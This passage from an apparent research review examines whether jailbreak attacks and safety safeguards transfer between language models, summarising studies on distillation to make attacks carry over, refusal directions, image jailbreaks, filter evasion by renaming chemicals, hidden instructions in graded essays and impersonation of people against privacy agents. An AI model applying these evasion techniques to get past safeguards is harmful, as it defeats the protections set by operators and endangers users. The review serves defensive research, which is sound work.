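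Pairs of models with high similarity always had high transfer scores. Scores for pairs with low similarity varied, and some were high, so low similarity does not rule out attacks carrying over. Similarity and transfer scores were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This is only a correlation, and other things could explain it. Models from one family share training data and methods, which could make them similar internally and give them the same gaps in their safety training, without either causing the other. The researchers also chose the layer at which they measured similarity because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

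### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity between models experimentally. They used distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They developed attacks on the student and tested them on the teacher. The training data included the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but none of its answers to harmful ones. To preserve the student's safety training, the researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals.

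They did this with three pairs of models, with the two models in each pair coming from different families. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher, both in the fixed set of prompts and among new attacks that the researchers developed on the student.

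The experiment is better evidence than the correlation because the teacher stayed the same and the student changed only through the extra training. Family, size and original safety training therefore cannot explain the gain. The result also fits the suspicion about Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs in a much less careful version of the same procedure.

With the fixed set of prompts, distillation changed which prompts counted as strong on the student, making them a better match for the prompts that worked on the teacher. The teacher had not changed, so each prompt was exactly as likely to work on it as before, but an attacker could now use the student to predict more accurately which ones would work. In the test with newly developed attacks, the attacker also ended up with different and more effective prompts.

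Distillation may also have changed more than similarity. For example, if the extra training made the student harder to attack, only the most powerful prompts would still count as strong, and those would tend to work better on any target. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help rule this out. If similarity is the cause, attacks on the original teacher should then improve much less. The researchers acknowledge that three pairs and one training setup are a limited test. They also acknowledge that transfer and similarity did not rise in step during training, and suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer.

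A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that attacks in which the model plays a persona transfer far more often than attacks that put the request in a cipher. The proposed reason is that models process ordinary language in similar ways, whereas a cipher depends on the quirks of one model. CipherChat's last place in Xu and colleagues' table fits this explanation. However, GPTFuzzer's templates are in ordinary language and succeeded only 7.8% of the time on the targets, so ordinary language may help an attack transfer but is not enough on its own.

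### What a successful suffix does inside the model

Similarity between models does not explain why one suffix transfers between a given pair of models and another does not. Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation in what they call the refusal direction, which is a model's average internal state for harmful prompts minus its average for harmless ones. In earlier research, subtracting this direction from a model's internal state made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

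They found three properties that go with successful transfer:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how strongly a request activates the refusal direction before the attacker adds a suffix. Requests with a low value are easier targets.
- **Suffix push** is how far the suffix moves the internal state away from refusal. If *v* is the refusal direction, *a* the internal state for the plain request and *a′* the state with the suffix added, the push is *a · v* − *a′ · v*.
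- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the internal state sideways, in directions that have nothing to do with refusal.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that included all three properties, using 990,000 combinations of request and suffix for each of the four language models. Suffix push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other properties at their average values, a push one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2 and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Refusal connectivity mattered most on Vicuna and had no clear effect on Llama 3.2. The sideways shift was less useful because a larger shift was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two.

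On every model, similarity in meaning between requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix developed for one request worked on another. Knowing that two requests were both about fraud, for example, helped little in predicting whether a suffix developed for one would work on the other.

Ball and colleagues also tested the push by changing the search to favour suffixes with a larger push. With the best of six settings, successes on Llama 3.2 rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000. This was an increase of more than half, but the success rate was still only 2.1%.

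Most of this evidence comes from moving a suffix between requests on one model. The main analysis tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. From Llama to Qwen, the same properties predicted success. From Qwen to Llama, there were too few successes to find a clear pattern. Together, the two studies make it reasonable to hypothesize that a suffix transfers when both models represent it similarly and it therefore pushes both away from refusal. Support for this is limited, because it comes from one pair of models in one direction.

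### Images that worked on only one model

Models with similar capabilities routinely fail to share image-based attacks, which is a problem for the combined account. Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Attackers can adjust the pixels of an image until the model complies with harmful requests, much as they can search for a suffix. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these images transfer, using more than 40 open-weight models.

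The images always worked on the model the researchers had optimised them for, but almost never on any other, even when the two models had the same image-processing component or the same underlying language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every other model.

The exceptions were nearly identical models. When the researchers started several models from the same initial state and trained some of them on additional data, an image optimised for one partly worked on the others. A judge's score for harmful and helpful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model the image was optimised for. An image could also partly transfer to a later stage of the same model's training, but the effect faded as training continued. An image optimised against eight near-copies of the target together transferred to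 the target almost completely. In one case, an image did not transfer at all between two models with the same starting point, where the second had gone through an extra first stage of training that adjusted only the component connecting the image processor to the language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find transferable images but do not claim that none exist. They tested only images that an attacker optimises pixel by pixel, which excludes, for instance, pictures of written instructions.

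Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that text attacks transfer when image attacks do not because of where each attack acts. An attack on the input can transfer because different models have learned to treat the same input in similar ways. An attack on a model's internal numbers usually cannot, because different models use those numbers differently. Suppose one model records how harmful a request is in the first of its internal numbers, and another records it in the second. Lowering the first number would disable the first model's harm warning but not the second's.

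They prove this for a simple case. One model turns an input *x* into a list of *H* internal numbers, *φ(x)*, and computes its output as a weighted sum, *w · φ(x)*. A second model rotates the internal numbers and adjusts the weights to compensate. The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects them equally. But if an attacker adds the same numbers *δ* directly to each model's internal list, the first model's output changes by *w · δ* and the second's by *w · Qδ*, where *Q* represents the rotation. These changes are equal for every *δ* only if the rotation leaves *w* unchanged.

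If the rotation is random, the attack is as likely to backfire on the second model as to help. For the strongest attack of a given size, the average effect on the second model, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(π*H*)) of the effect on the first, where *H* is the length of the models' internal lists of numbers. Llama-3-8B's lists have 4,096 numbers, so about 1.2% of the effect would remain.

Gupta and colleagues point out that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They attacked language models by inserting optimised numbers in place of the representations of words. These attacks did not transfer between independently developed models, but they did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that had different amounts and kinds of further training and whose internal numbers matched closely. The attacks varied a lot from run to run, which the researchers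 say limits what they can conclude about language models.

They argue that an image behaves like an attack on internal numbers because a component called a projector, which differs from model to model, converts it into internal numbers, whereas text reaches the language model as words from a fixed vocabulary. Two of their results support this explanation. Text suffixes optimised on two vision-language models worked up to 100% of the time on some other models but never on others. Attacks also transferred when they skipped the projector and directly optimised the numbers it would normally output.

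An image is an input too, and small changes to pixels do transfer between ordinary image classifiers, so the distinction between inputs and internal numbers doesn't explain much by itself. The explanation depends mostly on the claim that projectors differ. The later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, emphasizes this more and treats alignment between the models' internal numbers as the deciding factor. The experiments cover only systems with a separate projector, so they don't show whether the same explanation holds for models that process images and text together from the start.

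This theory is compatible with Angell and colleagues' findings, although the two studies can seem to disagree about whether models are similar inside. Angell and colleagues' measure ignores rotation, so two models can score as similar if they group prompts in the same way, even if they store the information in different places. Gupta and colleagues found such pairs among independent models. Some scored as high as 0.99 on a measure of overall structure, but all scored below 0.05 on whether the individual numbers matched. Similar structure may be enough for a text attack to carry over, while an attack on the internal numbers needs those numbers to match.

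### A shared weakness does not imply a shared repair

Even when two models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak, a safeguard that stops it on one may not stop it on the other. In the earlier detective novel example, Models A and B both refuse to name the murderer, but give the name away when a user asks for a quiz with an answer key. The operator then adds an instruction never to reveal the ending in any format. Model A follows it, but Model B gives more weight to the user's latest request and writes the quiz anyway. The safeguard fails on Model B because it relies on the model putting the operator's instruction ahead of the user's request.

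The missing premise is that Model B responds to the safeguard in the same way as Model A. Experiments on attack transfer give no direct evidence for this, because they usually involve no added safeguard. The premise is more plausible for some types of safeguard than for others.

A filter that checks only the user's text will block the same prompts on Model A and Model B, because its decision does not depend on the model. The benefit can still differ. Suppose the filter blocks 40 of 100 attack prompts. If all 40 would have worked on Model A but only 5 of them would have worked on Model B, the attack success rate falls by 40 percentage points on Model A and 5 on Model B. A filter that checks the model's replies is less certain to transfer, because models may word the same harmful answer differently. If Model B's answer key has "the gardener" in place of the murderer's name, a filter that searches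 for the name will miss it.

A safeguard instruction in the system prompt works only if the model keeps following it during an attack. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but a self-reminder in the system prompt stopped 96% of the successful attacks on Llama and only 16% on Mistral. The attack's success on both models therefore did not predict how well the same safeguard would work on each.

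The assumption that safeguard results transfer between models is weakest for safeguards that change a model's internal state. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a set of internal numbers from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, different classes less effective. This suggests that many jailbreaks work through a common mechanism, and that one repair can cover several attacks on the same model. Adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state is the same operation whether the purpose is to attack or to protect, so Gupta and colleagues' calculation applies to both. Unless the two models' internal numbers match, a correction copied from Model A would probably do little for Model B, even if every text jailbreak worked on both. The developer might still be able to use the same method to extract a new correction from Model B.

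Angell and colleagues conclude from their results that developers should rely more on classifiers outside the model. Their experiments give a reason to worry about protection that exists only in the model's weights, since an attacker can train an imitation of the model and use it to develop attacks. But they did not test classifiers, so in recommending them they are assuming that an attacker could not get around a classifier as easily.

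A safeguard can also carry over between models when an attack does not. An optimised image that works on one vision-language model may be useless against the next, but a filter that recognises malware in the replies could protect both. The same safeguard can help models with different weaknesses, as long as those weaknesses lead to output that it can catch.

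## Experiments that put the same safeguard on several models

Xu and colleagues tested five safeguards against 13 attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. On average, every safeguard lowered the attack success rate on both models. But the self-reminder, an instruction in the system prompt, reduced the rate by about 91% on Llama and only 31% on Mistral.

### Five safeguards on two models

The researchers ran each attack on 200 harmful requests, first without a safeguard and then with one safeguard at a time. Attacks that revise their prompts based on the model's replies could still do so when a safeguard was in place, but the researchers did not redesign any attack to beat a particular safeguard. GPT-4o was the main judge, and Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, was a second. People settled disagreements between the two, which matters because Llama Guard was also one of the five safeguards.

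Xu and colleagues use "defence success rate" to mean the fall in the ASR as a share of the ASR without the safeguard. For example, the CipherChat attack, which encodes the request, worked for 136 of the 200 requests on unprotected Mistral and for 14 with Llama Guard, so the defence success rate is 122/136, or 90%. The table gives the unweighted mean of this rate over the 13 attacks.

| Safeguard | How it works | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
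|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state guard | A classifier looks for signs of an attack in a language model's internal state as it reads the prompt, and blocks the prompt before any reply | 88% | 92% |
| Circuit breaker | Extra training disrupts the model's internal state when it turns towards harmful content | 71% | 77% |
| Llama Guard | A guard model classifies the user's prompt and blocks it if it seems unsafe | 69% | 58% |
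| Aligner | A second language model rewrites the finished reply to make it safer | 45% | 39% |
| Self-reminder | The system prompt reminds the model to answer safely | 31% | 91% |

The four safeguards other than the self-reminder rank in the same order on both models, so a deployer choosing among them would make the same choice from either set of results. The self-reminder ranks last on Mistral but nearly matches the best safeguard on Llama. It also uses few resources, adding about 87 tokens (words or parts of words) to each request and needing no extra memory, while the hidden-state guard needs nearly six gigabytes. Someone who had seen only the Llama results could therefore reasonably choose the least effective safeguard for Mistral.

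The hidden-state guard had the most consistent results, but this doesn't show that the two models have similar internal states. Xu and colleagues list the guard as needing only the protected model's inputs and outputs, and its extra memory is used by a model with seven billion parameters. The guard therefore probably reads the internal state of this separate model, and it would use the same separate model whichever model it protects.

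### Reversals behind similar averages

The circuit breaker's average results across attacks differ by only 5 percentage points between Mistral and Llama, and Aligner's differ by 6. But on a single attack, the typical gap is 24 points for the circuit breaker and 28 for Aligner. The averages are close because each safeguard does better on Mistral for about half of the attacks and better on Llama for the rest.

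| Safeguard | Attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | DrAttack (human-designed strategy, partly automated) | 23% | 97% |
| Circuit breaker | CodeAttacker (presents the request as code) | 80% | 29% |
| Aligner | ActorBreaker (builds up over several turns) | 65% | 2% |
| Aligner | AutoDAN-Turbo (another model writes the prompts) | 25% | 61% |
| Llama Guard | CipherChat (encodes the request) | 90% | 22% |
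| Llama Guard | ActorBreaker | 21% | 52% |

Some of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. CodeAttacker's successes fell from 146 to 29 on Mistral with the circuit breaker, but only from 115 to 82 on Llama. CipherChat's successes fell from 136 to 14 on Mistral with Llama Guard, and from 41 to 32 on Llama.

Llama Guard checks only the prompt, and CipherChat does not adjust its prompts to the model, so the filter should have blocked mostly the same prompts for both models. It presumably blocked most of the prompts that worked on Mistral but missed most of those that worked on Llama.

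The individual percentages need some caution because the researchers must sometimes have used different starting rates for different safeguards, perhaps from separate runs. For an attack called BON on Mistral, the defence success rate is 1.33% with the self-reminder and 97.83% with Llama Guard, and no single number of starting successes out of 200 can produce both. This could shift some figures, but it is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap in the self-reminder's averages when the self-reminder did better on Llama against all 13 attacks.

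Xu and colleagues also checked whether the safeguards made Llama worse at ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, logic and questions about American football. The self-reminder caused little or no loss of accuracy. However, none of these tasks sounds dangerous, so the 91% could still be partly due to the model becoming too quick to refuse.

The Mistral version dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024. The LLM-Adaptive attack nearly always worked on both. It rarely or never worked on some newer models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, but the researchers did not add safeguards to those models.

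A much larger experiment suggests that safeguards usually help on a new model to some extent. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine safeguards on 49 models and reports that they consistently cut the ASR by about a third to a half, with larger gains on more vulnerable models. This supports the weakest claim of transfer, that the effect has the same direction on different models. But those figures pool the safeguards, and a deployer has to choose a particular one. In Xu and colleagues' results, the five safeguards together stop 61% of successful attacks on Mistral and 71% on Llama, figures that don't show how the self-reminder performed on each model.

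### Copying a finished prompt to another model

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, tested how well a safeguard prompt works when someone copies it unchanged. They studied a university course in which a language model graded essays and some students hid instructions in their essays to get higher marks. With the safeguard prompt, they asked the model to check each essay for these instructions.

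The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to write the safeguard prompt. In each round, it rewrote the attacks to get past the current safeguard, then rewrote the safeguard to catch the best attack. The prompt began as a general request to look for out-of-place instructions. By the eighth round, it covered indirect appeals and conditional requests, and told the model to flag an essay if in doubt. The table shows the share of 143 manipulated student essays that each model caught with these prompts.

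| Model | Starting prompt | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (source) | 8% | 78% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 21% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 7% | 15% |

The final prompt was better than the starting prompt on every model, but the size of the improvement varied. Liu and colleagues describe the transferability as strong, which is fair for Gemini-2.5-flash, but GPT-4.1-nano still missed 85% of the manipulated essays. With the final prompt, the two models that did badly flagged very few essays, and they correctly passed all 100 harmless ones.

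Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, moved safeguards between models in simulations of AI agents that handle email and messages for people. A protected agent holds someone else's private information, such as the details of a criminal accusation, and an attacking agent tries to get it. The leakage score is 100% if the protected agent reveals everything in its first action, lower if it takes longer or reveals less, and 0% if it reveals nothing.

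A language model read transcripts of these conversations and rewrote the two agents' instructions in turn. With both agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, the attacker learned to claim falsely that the person concerned had consented, which produced a leakage score of 76.0%. The search then found a *consent rule* requiring explicit confirmation from that person, which cut the score to 2.5%. The attacker next learned to impersonate the person, which raised the score to 42.2%. The search then found an *identity check*, a step-by-step procedure for verifying who sent each message, which cut the score to 7.1%.

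Zhang and Yang then gave the same instructions to other models acting as the protected agent.

| Protected model | False consent: leakage before and after adding the consent rule | Impersonation: leakage with the consent rule and with the identity check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (source) | 76.0% → 2.5% | 42.2% → 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.2% → 0.0% | 6.8% → 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 39.4% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 2.4% |
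| gpt-oss-20B | 48.8% → 3.6% | 11.7% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.9% → 5.1% | 9.4% → 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.1% → 29.3% | 17.1% → 16.1% |

The consent rule reduced leakage on all six models, but the more elaborate identity check clearly reduced it on only three. The last three models in the table showed no sign of a benefit from the identity check. The small rise in leakage on Qwen3-32B is weak evidence that the check made things worse, because the tests covered only five scenarios.

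The researchers also tried to save money by developing a replacement for the identity check with GPT-4.1-nano, which costs a quarter as much as GPT-4.1-mini. They tested the results on GPT-4.1-mini against the impersonation attack. A safeguard developed with nano as the protected model left 23.3% leakage, which was worse than the identity check's 7.1% but much better than the consent rule's 42.2%. When they repeated the search with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the new safeguard left 6.6%, so finding the original identity check was not just luck.

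In another version of the search, GPT-4.1-mini was the protected model and nano was only the attacker. The resulting safeguard left 20.7% leakage, nearly as much as the one developed with nano as the protected model, even though its protected model had not changed. It had only been developed against a weaker attacker. A safeguard that performs poorly on a new model may therefore have been weak on the original model too, and the stronger attack may have exposed that weakness.

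### Repeating the method on each model

Han and Zhu (2025) got more encouraging results in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* with a safeguard they call the Purple Agent. (In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds, as an attacker responds to a safeguard.) The Purple Agent keeps a list of dangerous prompts and blocks any new prompt that is very close in meaning to one on the list. It adds any prompt that jailbreaks the model to the list. After a harmless exchange, it also generates possible follow-up prompts, tries them on the model, and adds any that succeed.

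The researchers counted successful jailbreaks in 100 rounds of an automated search and averaged the counts over five runs. They used both a basic search and one that concentrates on the most promising lines of attack.

| Model | Basic search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 → 7.2 (79% fewer) | 46.4 → 17.7 (62% fewer) |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 → 7.4 (75% fewer) | 31.0 → 18.0 (42% fewer) |
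| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.2 → 14.2 (46% fewer) | 36.0 → 23.4 (35% fewer) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.2 → 19.4 (29% fewer) | 33.8 → 27.2 (20% fewer) |

Fewer jailbreaks succeeded on all four models, although the reductions on Llama are small compared with the variation between runs and could be due to chance. Han and Zhu conclude that the approach is "model-agnostic", which is true in the sense that they did not retrain any of the models. The Purple Agent builds a new list for each model by querying it, so the experiment shows that the method transfers, but not whether a list built on DeepSeek-V3 would protect Llama.

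The count of successful prompts probably also makes the safeguard look better than it is, because many of the prompts that succeeded without the Purple Agent were close variants of one another. Blocking the variants lowers the count, but an attacker who needs only one harmful answer may already have it. Han and Zhu also infer from the small number of blocks that the safeguard rarely interferes with ordinary use, but they did not test this with harmless prompts.

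Liu and colleagues also ran their whole procedure from the beginning on other models, which allows a direct comparison between copying a safeguard and repeating the method. After four rounds, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite caught 89% of the manipulated essays with a prompt developed on that model, compared with 21% using the prompt copied from GPT-4.1-mini after the same number of rounds. However, it also wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless essays with its own prompt and none with the copied one. GPT-4.1-nano's detection rate improved less, from 7% with the copied prompt to 34% with its own.

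This matters to a deployer because copying a published prompt is free, while repeating the search requires access to the new model, a set of attacks and the money to run them. The deployer may still learn from someone else's success, but has to redo much of the work.

### Does it depend on how well a model follows instructions?

Xu and colleagues think the self-reminder is less effective on Mistral because Mistral's safety training is weaker, so the reminder has less to reinforce. Zhang and Yang assume, without testing it, that a detailed safeguard like the identity check needs a model that is good at following instructions. The first explanation is about a model's inclination to refuse, while the second is about its ability to carry out a procedure. A very capable model might follow a ten-step checklist perfectly and still have little tendency to refuse harmful requests.

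Some evidence supports the explanation based on inclination. Xu and colleagues list a system prompt as the only safety method used for Mistral, whereas Llama's developer also trained it on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. That training alone did almost nothing to stop the LLM-Adaptive attack, but the attack rarely worked when the self-reminder was added. The training may have given Llama a tendency to refuse that the attack suppressed and the reminder restored.

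The reminder did protect Mistral against some attacks. It stopped 78% of the successful attacks that used translation and 70% of those that used GPTFuzzer's templates, but none of those that used Flip or DrAttack. A general weakness in Mistral's safety training doesn't explain this difference. In Niloy and Rahaman's 20-prompt test, a self-reminder also helped Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B equally.

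The evidence on ability is also mixed. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, did badly with the consent rule, the identity check and the copied essay prompt, as the explanation predicts. It scored 34% even with a prompt developed for it, which suggests that ability was part of the problem. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite also did badly with the copied prompt, but it scored 89% with its own prompt, so it could do the task when the instructions suited it.

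Zhang and Yang's results for gpt-oss-20B show another problem with the explanation. Users can set how much this model reasons before it acts. At the lowest setting, replacing the consent rule with the identity check barely changed leakage from impersonation, which went from 11.7% to 11.6%. At the highest setting, leakage fell from 25.2% to 11.0%. Leakage with the identity check was about the same at both settings, so the larger drop doesn't show that more reasoning helped the model follow the procedure. The drop was larger mainly because impersonation had caused more leakage under the consent rule at the highest setting.

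The ability to follow instructions therefore matters, but "stronger models benefit more" is not a reliable rule for choosing a safeguard. A cleaner test would take one model at several stages of its safety training and give each version the same reminder against the same attacks. The versions would differ in their inclination to refuse but have the same size and mostly the same abilities. Helm and colleagues choose safeguards according to how similarly two models behave, without trying to establish the cause.

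### Safeguards that do not rely on instructions

If instructions were the main obstacle to transfer, safeguards that act directly on a model's internal state should work more evenly across models. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, compared several such safeguards on three models from 2024. Most push the internal state in a chosen direction, for example towards refusal. TERM, the researchers' own method, has no fixed direction. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text with the spread while the model was reading the prompt. If attention becomes unusually diffuse, TERM weakens or reverses the changes made by one layer.

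Dang and colleagues also report a "defense success rate", but they define it as the share of all attacks that fail, so it is above zero even without a safeguard. The table shows their figures converted to ASRs, averaged over seven kinds of attack.

| Safeguard | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 59% | 70% |
| CAST | 37% | 58% | 66% |
| InferAligner | 28% | 34% | 29% |
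| Surgical | 24% | 60% | 21% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23% | 30% | 58% |
| AdaSteer | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| TERM | 3% | 2% | 11% |

Surgical greatly reduced the attack success rate on Llama and Gemma but not on Qwen, and Jailbreak Antidote worked much better on Llama and Qwen than on Gemma. These gaps are about as large as the self-reminder's, so safeguards other than instructions also transfer unevenly. Side effects varied too, as Surgical raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from 5.6% to 17.6% but lowered Gemma's from 13.7% to 9.4%.

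AdaSteer and TERM worked well on all three models, so a safeguard's results need not be uneven across models. TERM's lead deserves some scepticism because its inventors ran the comparison and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. They also picked the layer it acts on separately for each model. As with the Purple Agent, the method carried over, but someone had to fit it to each model.

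The researchers then tested TERM on newer models, including six sizes of Qwen3. It cut the attack success rate from 55% to 13% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 33% to 32% on the 8-billion model and from 20% to 15% on the 32-billion model. Models from the same developer and generation can respond very differently to the same safeguard, and the effect did not steadily rise or fall with size. On Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model tested, the attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time without TERM and 4.4% with it, but the researchers did not adapt those attacks to the safeguard.

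## Filters outside the model and protection trained into it

A filter that works only on text is easy to install in front of any model, because it doesn't touch the weights or the internal state and works even if the model is bad at following instructions. However, the number of harmful answers it prevents still depends on the model behind it.

### Where the model matters to a filter

An input filter that reads only the prompt blocks the same inputs whichever model comes after it. Wang and colleagues call the share of attacks that a filter lets through its "pass guardrail rate". On the same attacks, an input filter's rate carries over from one model to another, but the attack success rate (ASR) does not.

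In this invented example, a tester has 700 plain attacks and 300 disguised ones. A filter blocks 90% of the plain attacks and 20% of the disguised ones, whether or not they would have worked. A weak model complies with 60% of each kind. A strong model refuses every plain attack but complies with 40 of the 300 disguised ones.

| Invented figures | Plain attacks (700) | Disguised attacks (300) | ASR |
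|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 420 succeed | 180 succeed | 60% |
| Weak model with filter | 42 succeed | 144 succeed | 18.6% |
| Strong model alone | 0 succeed | 40 succeed | 4% |
| Strong model with filter | 0 succeed | 32 succeed | 3.2% |

The filter lets through the same 310 prompts for both models. On the weak model, it lowers the ASR by 41.4 points and stops 69% of the successful attacks. On the strong model, it lowers the ASR by 0.8 points and stops 20%, because the model already refused everything the filter was good at catching. Llama Guard's results against encoded requests, where it stopped 90% of successful attacks on Mistral and 22% on Llama, may be a real case of this overlap. The filter also blocks the same harmless requests in front of both models, although the strong model benefits much less from it.

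An output filter depends on the model more directly, because the model writes the text the filter checks. Suppose an attacker sends a request in a cipher. One model can't decode it and gives a confused answer, so the filter has nothing to catch. A second model decodes it and answers in plain English, and the filter blocks the answer. A third model answers in the cipher, so the filter has to read the cipher too. Similarly, a filter trained mostly on English may work well behind a model that answers in English but badly behind one that answers in the user's language.

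In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a weakness of this kind in an earlier version of Anthropic's filters. Attackers got the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, so the output filter received what looked like a text about something like food flavourings. In the detective novel example, a user could tell the model to call the murderer "the lighthouse". A filter that reads only the reply can't connect "the lighthouse did it" to the murderer. The researchers therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request.

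These disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack that broke up the request and disguised the output, and 49% under another. A filter that forces attackers to use such disguises therefore gives some protection even when it fails to catch the answer. A more capable model would probably lose less accuracy, so the same filter would give less protection. This is a guess, because Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on only one model.

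### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

A filter's verdicts may depend heavily on the attack, even if they don't depend on the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, classifying 85.3% of the prompts correctly. It was right on 91.0% of the 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of the 145 new prompts.

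This is a failure to transfer across attacks, which is separate from transfer across models. The prompts changed while the filter stayed the same, and all ten filters were tested without a model behind them. Qwen3Guard might catch the same third of the new attacks whichever model it protects, in which case its verdicts would transfer perfectly between models even though its detection rate would be poor on all of them.

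Part of the drop could come from the different mixes of prompts in the two groups. The public group included 500 harmless prompts, which most guard models correctly allow, while the new group included only 10. This explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop, since Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

For Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly all of the 26.2-point drop that Young reports. The totals imply that the model caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it was about equally bad at both. Young singles out IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising, with a drop of only 6.5 points, but this is not much of a recommendation because the model started from a low level. It caught about half of the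 harmful prompts in each group and gave the right verdict on only two thirds of the harmless ones.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that the test cannot establish this. The new prompts were also different in kind, since many presented a request as ordinary business or research. The ten guard models together misjudged 96.8% of the prompts with a business framing. In one example, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. An honest employee could send the same message, so letting it through is not clearly a mistake. The labellers agreed closely on the new prompts, but Young wrote those prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed. The drop is probably real, but I would not read 33.8% as the share of real attacks that Qwen3Guard would catch.

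Details of the set-up can matter as much as the choice of filter. When Young changed only the template that presents the prompt to the guard model, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one percentage point. Two of the guard models also answered the harmful request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. These answers are dangerous only if the product shows them to someone, but a product that expects a verdict still needs a way to handle a missing one.

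Other kinds of filter also miss some attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that filters that flag improbable text work mainly against attacks with unreadable suffixes. Filters based on a prompt's meaning can miss attacks such as DrAttack, which hide the harmful request inside innocent-looking text. Either filter will miss the same attacks when a deployer moves it to a new model, so the deployer depends on the new model to refuse them.

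### Using small models to test a prompt

Defenders can also use the fact that attacks tend to carry over between models. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) try each prompt on a "draft" model before the real model receives it. The draft model has 125 or 135 million parameters and writes 20 replies, which the user never sees. Llama Guard 2 then reads each reply together with the prompt, and the system rejects the prompt if more than 15% of the replies (at least four of the 20) are unsafe. The filter can therefore judge replies, as an output filter does, without having to run the large model first.

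The researchers developed attacks on three large models: Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. The better of the two draft models missed an average of 32.4% fewer attacks than Llama Guard 2 did when it read only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG, the suffix search that Zou and colleagues introduced, but under 8% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. This fits how often the attacks transferred between models. For some pairs, up to 88% of GCG prompts worked on both the large model and the small one, while most AutoDAN rates were below 20%.

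The drafts also reduced missed attacks by an average of 17.4% compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the large model's actual reply. But the standard deviation was 44.7, so the drafts must have done worse in some settings. Their speed advantage is clearer, since the draft system rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full reply could take more than five minutes on Qwen. Both approaches accepted about 98% of harmless prompts, although these were ordinary writing and reasoning tasks rather than requests that sound dangerous.

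The draft system's verdict does not depend on the large model, but its usefulness depends on the two models responding similarly to a prompt. An attacker could choose a cipher that the large model can decode and the small one cannot, so that all 20 drafts are harmless nonsense. Cai and colleagues argue that differences in vocabulary between the models make it hard to design a prompt that works on only one of them. Their argument is more convincing for finely tuned suffixes than for ciphers, which need no tuning. The gap in ability presumably also widens as the large model improves, so the deployer may need to replace the draft model when upgrading the large one.

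### Anthropic's classifiers on successive models

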